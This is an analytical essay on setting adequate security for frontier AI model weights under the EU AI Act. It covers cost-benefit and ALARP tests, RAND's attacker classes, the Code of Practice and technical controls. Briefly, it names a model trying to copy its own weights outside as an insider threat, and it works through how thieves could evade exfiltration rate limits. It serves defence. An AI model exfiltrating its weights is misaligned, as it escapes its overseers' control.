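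Later work relaxes some of the model's assumptions, with differing results. The original model fixes the probability of an attack, whatever the defender does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and gains, and finds that following the original model often leads to spending too little. In some cases the defender's best choice is to spend as much as the whole potential loss, far above the 37% ceiling. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) spreads the decision over several periods and finds that a coming shift in technology can reduce the best level of spending. A provider expecting much better protected chips next year might reasonably delay some of its spending. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*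 (2025) covers attacks that arrive in bursts, which the original cannot represent because its parameters are constant. All three papers make the model more realistic but add quantities that a provider would have to estimate.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law also weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk, but it favours safety. The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Safety engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

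HSE has no formula for when a measure's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but holds that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the risk. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE publishes. A measure that protects workers can cost up to three times its benefit before they would rule it out. For measures that protect the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

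With a factor of ten in the theft example, the provider would keep spending until an extra euro prevented less than ten cents of public loss. That puts a ten inside the square root:

- 10 × vLα = 10,000
- z = (√10,000 − 1) / 10^-7 = €990 million
- chance of theft = 0.2 / 100 = 0.2%

Several of HSE's working rules suit foundation models well. A firm's ability to afford a measure does not count, so a start-up could not cite a lack of money to justify guarding a dangerous model less well than a large company would. Inspectors should give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. A measure that is too expensive to apply everywhere may still be practicable where the risk is highest. For example, a provider might find it absurd to search every employee's bag but reasonable to search people leaving the room that houses the model weights.

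Under the rules, the sacrifice made for security also includes more than money. If strict access controls slow down research, the lost work counts, but the project's commercial viability does not. An older data centre can lawfully have more remaining risk than a new one, because adding protection to an existing building costs more than designing it into a new one.

ALARP still requires an estimate of the risk, so most of the uncertainty about v, α and L remains. With the factor of ten, the answer ranges from €315 million if α is 10^-6 to about €3.1 billion if it is 10^-8. But ALARP makes the provider bear the consequences of this uncertainty, because it has to show that a missing measure would have been grossly disproportionate. A provider that compares costs with expected losses can instead resolve each doubt in its own favour. To check a provider's case under ALARP, an inspector has to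 understand the technology well enough to suggest measures the provider left out. HSE expects more rigorous arguments when the initial risk is greater, so a frontier model would presumably require a detailed written case.

### A limit on the risk that remains

Some risks may be too great to accept, however expensive they are to reduce. The chairman of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the safety regulator, HSE, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, which it did (HSE, 1988). HSE's cost-benefit principles (copy held by UKOPA, 2004) rule out any activity in the "unacceptable region", whatever the cost, unless the operator can change it enough to bring the risk down.

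NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* describes two numerical levels of yearly radiation dose that the UK's nuclear regulator uses. The upper level is usually a legal maximum, and the lower is a very low dose that counts as "broadly acceptable". Between the two, an operator has to keep reducing the dose as far as is reasonably practicable.

A great advantage of a published limit is that a public authority openly decides how much danger other people must live with. The limit also does not depend on what protection costs. If the authority set the limit for theft at one in a thousand, the provider in the example would have to spend €1.99 billion or do without the model.

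Unlike radiation exposure, the chance that an intelligence service will steal a file can't be measured with an instrument. A provider could hire teams to attempt the theft, but about 3,000 independent attempts would all have to fail to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand succeeds. Real thieves might also be more skilled than the testers. Defining the limit by the kind of attacker the protections must stop avoids the need for such a figure, though someone still has to choose which kind.

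### What the AI Act's wording allows

Lawyers disagree about which of these methods fits the AI Act, and a dispute over medical devices shows what can go wrong. EU law required device makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and an international standard treated this as much the same as ALARP. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the Commission objected in 2010. The European version of the standard then called for reducing all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risks, and one trade publication advised companies that wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document.

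The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used the same phrase for high-risk systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that it was unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure, and that companies would still weigh costs but hide that they were doing so. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" until the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They also suggested ALARP as a compromise, partly because its rising factor suits AI, where some of the worst outcomes are improbable but very severe.

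One account of what "reasonable" means draws largely on negligence law. Courts consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions cost, and how far they would interfere with a useful activity. For example, almost nobody wants a speed limit of 5 km/h, even though it would prevent many deaths. Judges rarely put numbers on these factors and mostly look for precautions that are clearly too weak or too burdensome for the risk. A provider could therefore fail the test by protecting a dangerous model too little, and a regulator could fail it by demanding measures that made a harmless model useless.

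The final Act kept Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but dropped "reasonably", so the text alone could support a demand for every technically possible measure. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a more moderate reading based on proportionality and reasonable practicability. On this reading, the Act's banned uses correspond to risks that are never acceptable. Providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing risk until a further step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and should not deploy a system if the remaining risk is still unacceptable.

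This would give "appropriate" a usable stopping point, and it combines reasonable practicability with a limit on the remaining risk. But the Act does not mention gross disproportion, and the Commission has already rejected a similar reading of similar words. Teichmann's argument also relies mainly on Article 9, which covers risk management for high-risk systems. Providers of systemic-risk models come under Article 55 instead, where the argument has less support. That support is mostly a phrase in Recital 115, which says that security measures should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

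Even the risks in that phrase are hard to define. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that the Act's test for placing a model in the stricter class refers to the model's capabilities, while a separate article defines systemic risk. Read literally, the capability test would cover any of the most advanced models, even one with near-perfect safeguards. The paper argues that a model must also pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. A provider has to settle this question before it can weigh protection against "the risks".

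The Act's division between "cybersecurity" and "robustness" also causes confusion because researchers use the words differently. They call a model's resistance to deliberately crafted inputs "adversarial robustness", but Nolte and colleagues place it under cybersecurity because the Act reserves "robustness" for unintended problems. The confusion arose partly because the EU changed its own usage. Its 2019 ethics guidelines treated resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, the Commission's 2021 draft moved it to cybersecurity, and one recital still follows the old usage.

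A good "robustness score" that a provider shows a regulator may therefore be evidence about either duty. The score also depends on which measure of accuracy the provider chooses. Nolte and colleagues explain that researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and altered data, so a model can look more robust under one accuracy measure than another.

The distinction also affects which method to choose. Engineers can often estimate from past data how frequently accidental faults will occur. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their approach when they fail, so their success rate last year may be a poor guide to next year's. Expected losses and numerical limits, the two methods that depend most on probabilities, are therefore better suited to robustness, which Article 55 mostly leaves out.

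### Whether the law should stay vague

Words like "adequate" are useful in legislation because they still apply when technology changes. A legislator who listed required controls in 2021 would have had chatbots in mind at best, and could hardly have covered agents that read email and run code. A duty to provide adequate protection covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also lets a provider replace an old control with a better one without asking permission.

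The law can specify how to decide what protection is enough even if it leaves the specific controls open. British law has required "reasonably practicable" measures for decades, while inspectors have revised what counts as good practice. EU law could likewise name a test, such as gross disproportion, and leave the controls to guidance that the Commission updates.

The objection to vague wording is that it lets each provider decide how much protection is enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in favour of lower costs. They also take seriously the objection that engineers would have to make judgements about social value before anyone has used the system, when even judges find such judgements difficult. They reply that a stricter-sounding rule only passes these judgements to standards bodies, whose members come mostly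 from the technology industry and have little experience of weighing competing public interests.

One proposal for keeping providers from being too lenient with themselves is that the law should give risk more weight than cost and resolve doubts in favour of precaution. Regulators would issue detailed guidance, with input from the people affected. For security, this suggests that different kinds of decisions belong to different people. Engineers in a standards body are well placed to decide how to encrypt a file, but how much danger the public should accept from a stolen model is a political question.

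For now, each provider largely decides for itself how much protection a vaguely worded requirement demands. Defenders of vague wording can argue that this decision is only provisional, because a regulator can reject it and a court can make the final ruling. Britain's experience only partly supports that argument. Although the *Edwards* case dates from 1949, HSE still finds "little guidance from the courts" on what reasonable practicability means. The principle works largely because inspectors visit many similar workplaces and compare them with published good practice. Frontier AI has only a few providers, and the EU's power to enforce Article 55 is only months old, so regulators have had little opportunity to build up anything comparable.

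Of the five methods, reasonable practicability seems best for a provider that has to choose today, with a list of basic controls as a minimum. It takes the public's losses into account, and it can work with rough estimates because the provider has to justify leaving a measure out. A regulator could ask for that justification in writing even before the meaning of "adequate" is settled. The provider would first have to identify whom it is guarding against, because a measure that is pointless against a careless employee may be worth its cost against a spy.

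## Setting the security goal by naming the attackers

A model provider can set its security goal by naming the strongest attacker it intends to stop, then working out which protections would stop that attacker. Safes are rated in a similar way, by the tools a burglar carries and how many minutes he needs. Of the attempts to define "adequate" security, this approach has come closest to producing a specific level. The research institute RAND published the original scale of security levels based on this approach in 2024, and the EU's Code of Practice nearly made one of those levels the minimum for every systemic-risk model.

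### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND (2024) sorts attacks into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior advantages behind each attack. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which should stop attacks in that class.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Advantages at the start | Typical attackers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
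| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
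| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their few top priorities | SL5 |

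Each class describes a single operation, so one country can appear in two rows. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

The steps between classes are uneven in ways the budgets don't show. The budget grows only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, the same as from an amateur to a lone professional. But OC4's $10 million, spread over 100 people for a year, is $100,000 each, which would barely cover their salaries. An OC4 operation depends on things the state has already paid for, such as tapped cables and a stock of unpublished software flaws. Because a state can cheaply reuse an attack it has already developed, RAND warns against judging a defence by what it would cost to break.

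OC3 is the most mixed class. RAND grouped gangs with insiders because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. RAND's insider might be a senior researcher with wide access and little money. If a foreign intelligence service recruits that researcher, the operation fits better in OC4 because it combines an insider's access with a state's resources. A provider that promises to stop "insiders" should say whether it includes those recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

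### From the attacker to the protections

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts helped rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic defences.

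Using the ratings as a guide, RAND placed each protection in the lowest level whose attackers were rated above 1 for the attack it counters. For example, if reading data from a computer's stray radio emissions were rated 1 for criminals and 3 for intelligence services (these ratings are invented), shielding against it would enter at SL4, and a provider aiming for SL3 could leave it out. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, partly so that a second layer would hold if one failed. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

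Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route. For example, a provider with excellent network security has not reached a level if it has forgotten about a second copy of the weights.

RAND's promise weakens towards the top of the scale. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. The word "most" also appears in the definition of SL4, and it matters when attackers can keep trying. If an SL4 system stopped 99 of every 100 standard state operations, and one state made 100 independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one success would be:

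1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

No state is likely to spend its whole year's effort on one company, but several states might share an interest in the same model.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 protections would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of employees with access to them falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unjustified. Specialists therefore mean roughly the same thing by "SL3", but two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a system had reached SL4.

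The scale also covers less than Article 55 does. RAND considered only the theft or copying of weights, and left out data poisoning and most prompt injection. A provider could reach SL3 and still release a model with a back door that someone planted in the training data. The scale doesn't specify which level a particular model needs. RAND offers its lists of protections as a way to compare a company's protections with the attackers they would probably stop, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

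### Later additions to the scale

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the scale to the unpublished techniques that companies use to train models. These techniques are valuable because they reduce the computation a rival needs to train its own model. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better techniques. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years' worth of techniques could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation.

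Training techniques are also harder to guard than weights, because a researcher can explain one in conversation, while a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes for stealing techniques. Six are specific to techniques, such as learning them from former employees or reading them over someone's shoulder. Experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, because they depend on the victim's mistakes, like leaving a password exposed. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2, so a provider that claims "SL3" should say which assets it means. Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions algorithms as well as weights.

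SL5 has a rough specification, but no one can yet build all of it. RAND's 2024 list includes equipment that did not exist at the time, such as tamper-resistant devices designed to run AI models, but excludes anything that would need novel research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a list of measures for protecting techniques from the same attackers. At the top two levels, they expect measures such as shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They doubt that companies can achieve all of these without government help. They advise any company that might eventually need this protection to start planning now for the parts that take years, such as buildings and supply chains.

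### How the Code of Practice dropped its minimum

RAND's scale nearly gained legal weight in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) asked signatories to protect unreleased weights, and the information critical to training them, against insiders and "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries". The protections had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". A provider that could reasonably foresee an attack from OC4 would have had to advance research on stronger protections and implement them, in line with at least SL4.

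The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets the required outcome and turns most of the measures into examples. This change followed complaints that the previous draft prescribed too many specific measures.

The final Code, published that July, largely reverses the third draft's approach of fixing a security level and leaving the choice of protections open. Under Measure 6.1, each provider defines its own Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and must take account of what the provider's models can do now and what it expects them to do later. The Code no longer sets SL3 as a minimum. It still cites RAND's work as an example of guidance, and providers must explain in their reports to the EU's AI Office how far their protections align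 with such guidance or standards. An appendix again lists specific protections, although a provider may replace them with others that achieve the same objectives.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates the practical effect. In the version for the Code's third draft, an imaginary company promises at least SL3 for all its models. The version for the final Code requires SL3 only at particular thresholds, for example before the company develops a model that can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these thresholds, so a real company could choose others.

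### Whether providers should choose their own attackers

The Code does not explain why the minimum was removed, but there are good arguments for removing it. RAND did not design its scale as a compliance test, and 32 interviews are a weak basis for a rule that binds companies across Europe. A fixed level also sets the same requirement for every systemic-risk model. A model that was trained with barely more than 10^25 operations and is mediocre at hacking and biology might not justify the cost of stopping a criminal syndicate, while providers of dangerous models could treat SL3 as all the law requires. Attackers' abilities also change, so a level that was demanding in 2025 could be too low a few years later.

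RAND made the main opposing argument before the Code existed. It observed that general security frameworks had moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. It warned that without some common reference, "different organizations can reach wildly different conceptions" of what stopping a given attacker requires. Letting a company set its own requirements may be acceptable when it risks only its own money, but when a model's theft would mostly harm other people, the company can save money by choosing to defend only against weak attackers.

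The Code limits this freedom in two ways. Providers must make the risk from theft "acceptable", and "other expected threat actors" could include a foreign intelligence service if the provider has reason to expect one. The maker of a leading model would find it hard to argue that no state is interested. But providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and expecting an attacker does not determine how much of that attacker's effort the defences must withstand. The two providers with comparable models, one guarding against gangs and the other against spies, could both write a Security Goal that looks complete. The AI Office would have to challenge the weaker goal through that provider's risk assessment, which would be slower and less certain than checking whether the provider had reached SL3.

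The drafters also gave up SL3, the part of the scale with the firmest support. Experts mostly agreed on what it involves, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge its equivalent for techniques to be achievable without making a company unrecognisable. The drafters could have compromised by presuming that a systemic-risk model needs SL3 and letting a provider aim lower if it justified this in writing. That would have accommodated mediocre models while still giving other providers a default. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the final chapter could shape what the world expects of frontier developers, in which case the omission of SL3 matters outside Europe too.

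### What five companies have promised

Companies were naming attackers in voluntary safety frameworks before the Code asked them to. These frameworks change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' commitments with the Code's third draft, but both the commitments and the draft were soon out of date.

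The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and four frameworks from 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Later editions of those four may differ, so anyone judging a company's compliance should check for a newer one.

| Company and date | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Capability that calls for more protection |
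|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders | States that specifically target the company; sophisticated insiders | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons, or automated research; SL4 is then a recommendation for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No class named | No class named | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement |
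| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the RAND level it recommends, from SL2 to SL4 | Attackers above that level | SL2 for help with weapons, hacking or manipulation; SL3 for greatly accelerating AI research; SL4 for automating it |
| Meta, February 2025 | No class named | No class named | "High" or "critical" risk from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication | None stated |

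Anthropic's entries for attackers come from its ASL-3 security standard, whose scope it set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections.

Several of these commitments would have fallen short of the third draft. Google DeepMind's SL2 is meant to stop lone professionals, so a model that gave hackers substantial help could meet the company's recommendation even if a criminal syndicate could still steal it. Anthropic's standard covers more outside attackers than SL3 requires, because it includes states that attack many targets at once, but it excludes sophisticated insiders, including people RAND put in OC3. Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal to include "insider threats" but does not specify how capable the insiders are, so a provider could argue that covering ordinary employees is enough.

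The companies also disagree about which capabilities would be most dangerous if stolen. Google DeepMind recommends its highest level for models that automate AI research, presumably because a thief could use one to develop the other dangerous capabilities. Anthropic associates roughly SL4 with both automated research and novel weapons. OpenAI and Meta describe what a dangerous model can do but name no attacker, so outsiders can't easily tell when their protections fall short of the goal.

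### When no provider can reach the level

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It did not believe that ready-made products and ordinary industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its analysis also assumes that the state is foreign. A company is harder to protect if its own government might raid its offices or order its staff to cooperate.

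If a rule requires a security level that a provider cannot reach, the provider must stop development, break the rule or change it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy, citing RAND's judgement about SL5. The company now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and SL4 is in the second group. For the most dangerous models, its own plans include "moonshot" research to look for ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers.

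Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is strong for theft, because a spy who wants a frontier model needs only one copy and will steal it from the least secure of the companies with equally good models. Expensive protection at one company therefore prevents little harm until its rivals match it.

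But this is also an argument for a common minimum, which the Code once included but no longer does. The argument applies most clearly to SL4, which RAND considered very costly but did not call impossible. Competitive pressure is at least part of the obstacle to SL4, and a rule binding every provider would reduce that pressure. A common rule would not help with SL5 until someone develops the missing equipment. A regulator could still require providers to show progress towards it, much as the third draft would have required any provider that foresaw attacks by states to research stronger protections.

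Anthropic argues that security should match the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and that parties inside such a regime need not count as threats to one another's weights. The required level would then fall if the leading states joined one, without any change to the models. No such regime exists, and a provider would be taking a large risk if it relaxed its defences because of a treaty that a spy agency might ignore.

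### When AI improves the attackers

A second problem with a scale built on attackers' skill is that what attackers can do may change, and this affects the levels that providers can reach. RAND's experts rated what each class could do in 2024, and RAND cautioned that some of the ratings "might change substantially over time". Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions of the five classes unchanged. OC3 is still defined as ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and the definition doesn't mention what AI they use.

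The tools available to those ten people improved greatly in 2026, most visibly in the jumps that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in April. A provider can monitor a model it runs for misuse and ban the user, but it can do nothing about a free model on a criminal's own computers. Free models trail frontier models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, so a gang can expect to have unmonitored access to close to the frontier's hacking ability about half a year later.

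Labour is the part of RAND's definitions that AI affects most directly. If "several months" means four, an OC3 operation has 40 person-months of professional work and an OC4 operation has 1,200, which leaves the OC3 group 1,160 short. If it could rent AI agents for less than about $860 per month of equivalent work, its $1 million budget would cover the difference. It is uncertain whether agents can yet replace skilled attackers reliably, but running them is getting cheaper, which is probably not true of hiring experienced hackers.

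Even with more labour and skill, the gang could not legally tap a telephone network or place an officer in the company's research team, as an intelligence agency could. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts worried most about human spying, which better hacking software does little to change. In the tests, free models can lag further behind on long exercises than on narrow tasks, and neither kind of test involves stealing weights from a well-guarded data centre. The 2026 results are good evidence that hacking skill is becoming easier to obtain, but they don't show that a criminal syndicate can now defeat SL3.

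RAND requires four independent layers of security at SL4, twice as many as at SL3, partly because states know of many software flaws that nobody else does. If AI lets gangs find many such flaws too, that reason for separating SL4 from SL3 weakens. Under RAND's method, when an attack's rating for OC3 rises from 1 to 2, the measures against it become SL3 requirements. A provider that met the 2024 list for SL3 and has changed nothing since would then fall below SL3.

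Attackers also launch more attacks when each one is cheaper. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts instead of one benefits in the same way as the state in the earlier calculation, even if each attempt is no better than before.

Providers can use their newest models to search for flaws in their own systems months before attackers have models as good, and delaying a release extends this head start. The head start only helps if providers fix the flaws in time, including those in software they buy from others.

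The models also create a new kind of insider. A coding agent may have as much access to a company's systems as a senior engineer, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants could reveal restricted information to unauthorized staff. The third draft included AI systems among the insiders a provider must guard against, including a model that tries to copy its own weights to the outside. It is unclear from Measure 6.1 whether "insider threats" includes AI systems, but a provider that uses agents in its own research would be wise to assume it does.

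METR's template for the third draft sets SL3 as the protection for a model that can carry out cyberattacks with the sophistication and scale of a state, but SL3 assumes that criminals lack those abilities. Once criminals have access to such a model through theft, misuse or a free rival model, SL3 no longer describes the protection needed to keep them out.

A provider can avoid this by including the attacker's tools in its Security Goal. The goal could specify ten experienced professionals with several months, $1 million and the best hacking model anyone can download, instead of "criminal syndicates". The required protection would then rise whenever a stronger free model came out, without an amendment to the Code, and the provider would have to test its defences against that model soon after its release.

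## Choosing controls for the weights and the infrastructure

Once a provider has decided which attackers it wants to stop, it has to choose the locks, rules and software to do so. For companies that signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the starting point is Appendix 4. Parts 4.1 to 4.4 contain 18 objectives, each with a default measure, and a fifth part covers checking that the measures work. For example, one objective is accountability over every stored copy of the weights, and its default measure is a secure register of the devices and places where copies are stored.

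Measure 6.2 makes the objectives binding but lets a provider replace a default measure with another that achieves the same objective. Measure 7.3 requires the provider to justify the replacement in its report on the model to the EU's AI Office. For example, the default is to store encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip attached to one computer. A provider that rents its servers might instead keep the keys in a tamper-resistant device in its own building and argue that they are at least as hard to steal there. The provider could not replace encryption with a rule telling the cloud company's staff not to look at the weights, because a dishonest employee would ignore it.

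Some defaults, including confidential computing, the most demanding one, apply only "as appropriate". A provider that decides not to use confidential computing could argue that it is following the list and doesn't need to justify a replacement. It would still have to prevent unauthorised access to the weights while they are in use, and explain how its measures meet its Security Goal.

Many of the objectives call for "prevention", but no control can stop every attacker. Measure 6.2 ties the objectives to the Security Goal, so "prevention" is most sensibly read as stopping the attackers the provider has named. Two providers could therefore work from the same 18 objectives and build very different defences.

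### Keeping intruders off the network

Appendix 4.1 covers ways an attacker could break into any company, through a stolen password, a convincing email, an infected USB stick or a flaw in outdated software. Most of the default controls are familiar, such as two-step logins, email filters, rules on portable drives and regular updates. The list also includes 802.1X, a protocol that makes a device prove its identity before the network accepts it, and zero-trust architecture, which requires authorisation for every request, even from inside the building. A criminal who tricks an engineer into typing a password into a fake page still lacks the second login step. Even if the criminal controlled the engineer's laptop, its connection to the office network would not be enough to give access to the weights.

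These measures take little of researchers' time, except for updates. To install an update, a provider may have to pause a training run on thousands of chips. The provider may be tempted to wait until the run ends, but this could give an attacker who knows of the flaw it fixes several weeks to use it. Failures of these measures often leave traces, such as logins to one account from two countries within an hour, or last year's software on a server, which a scan can find.

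In May 2025, Anthropic described the protections behind its ASL-3 security standard. Its staff computers run only programs on an approved list, which blocks less sophisticated malware even after someone opens a malicious attachment. Researchers presumably have to wait for approval before trying a new tool.

### Tracking and encrypting every copy

A large model rarely exists in only one copy. Training software regularly saves snapshots in case of a crash, engineers load copies onto servers in several data centres, and researchers take others to fine-tune. A thief needs only one of these copies, so Appendix 4.2 adds alerts to the register to notify the security team when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage.

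Researchers can no longer freely move a snapshot to whichever machine is idle. A provider has to search its storage for model-sized files that nobody listed in the register. If it finds one, the register has failed. Without these searches, even a badly incomplete register will look fine.

None of the objectives in Appendix 4.2 includes checking that the weights are unaltered. A provider can add this check with little effort by recording a cryptographic hash of each copy. The hash is a short value that changes if even one weight changes, so servers can compare hashes each time they load the model.

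Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk or taps the cable between two data centres. The default is at least 256-bit security, which is far more than anyone can break by guessing keys. Modern processors encrypt so quickly that researchers would barely notice a delay. However, a provider that loses its keys can't recover the encrypted weights. Encryption also doesn't stop malware on a server from reading the weights after the server has decrypted them.

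The Code limits that exposure by having servers decrypt weights only into memory that empties when the power goes off. Mistakes are easy to miss. For example, when a program crashes, the computer may save the contents of its memory to disk to help engineers find the fault, which can accidentally leave an unencrypted copy of the weights there.

The last default in this group is to restrict physical data centre access to people who need it, and to inspect regularly for unauthorised people and devices. Few researchers ever enter a data centre, so this hardly affects their work.

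### Protecting the weights while the model runs

To answer a question, a chip normally has to work with decrypted weights. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read them from memory, and so can malware that has gained an administrator's powers. Confidential computing addresses this with processors that set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the administrator's own software cannot read. Loading a model takes four steps:

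1. The server starts the program that runs the model inside the protected area.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of that program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The provider's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. Engineers call this check attestation.
4. If both match, the key server sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected area, and the program decrypts the weights there.

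The staff of a rented data centre can then keep the model running without being able to copy it. This protection slows engineering, because engineers can't attach their usual debugging tools to a program whose memory they can't read, and each new version needs a newly approved fingerprint. Moving data in and out of the protected area also takes time, depending on the hardware and the workload.

A failed attestation is obvious because the model does not load, but a flaw in the chip is much harder to notice, since a compromised processor may still produce a valid signature. Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial versions of confidential computing, in some cases by attaching equipment to a machine in their possession, so the data centre still needs guards. Confidential computing also doesn't help if the approved program has a bug that sends out weights along with its answers.

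### Limiting what comes out

Researchers often need to use a model but don't need the file that contains it. Appendix 4.3 covers interfaces that take in a question or a fine-tuning job and return only the result. Security staff or automated tools must review the interface's code, and only a few people may bypass it to reach the weights directly. The provider must check the list of authorised people and programs at least every six months. Someone who changes teams just after a check could keep their access for almost six months, so a careful provider would also update the list whenever someone's job changes.

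At Anthropic in 2025, an employee who wanted direct access to the model weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expired automatically. These controls make one stolen account much less likely to expose the weights, but a researcher working at night may have to wake a colleague for approval. The approval requirement has probably failed if the second person approves every request within seconds. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do.

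The Code also suggests limiting the rate at which data can leave through an interface. This works because weights are so large. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and the time needed to send them out is:

time = bits to send / bits per second

- At 1 gigabit per second: (8 × 10^12) / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours
- At 10 megabits per second: (8 × 10^12) / 10^7 = 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days

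Suppose the monitoring team takes 24 hours to notice unusual traffic and cut it off.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send all the weights | Share gone after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | All |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 11% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1% |

With the 10-megabit limit, the thief gets about a ninth of the model, which is probably useless without the rest. Without the limit, the team would have to detect and stop the theft within 2.2 hours, even at night and on public holidays. A provider that cannot speed up its monitoring can get much the same benefit by limiting transfer speeds.

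These figures are somewhat optimistic. A thief who controls the servers could round each weight to half a byte, often with only a modest loss of quality, and finish in 4.6 days. If ten data centres hold copies and each has its own 10-megabit limit, the thief could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 22 hours. The provider therefore needs the register of copies to set its limits, and has to monitor the combined traffic from all the data centres.

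The limit also has to leave room for ordinary use. A service that produces two million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 64 megabits of text per second. The limit must be higher than that, and the thief can use the spare bandwidth. The thief could also send stolen data in place of some answers, but customers would soon complain about the missing ones.

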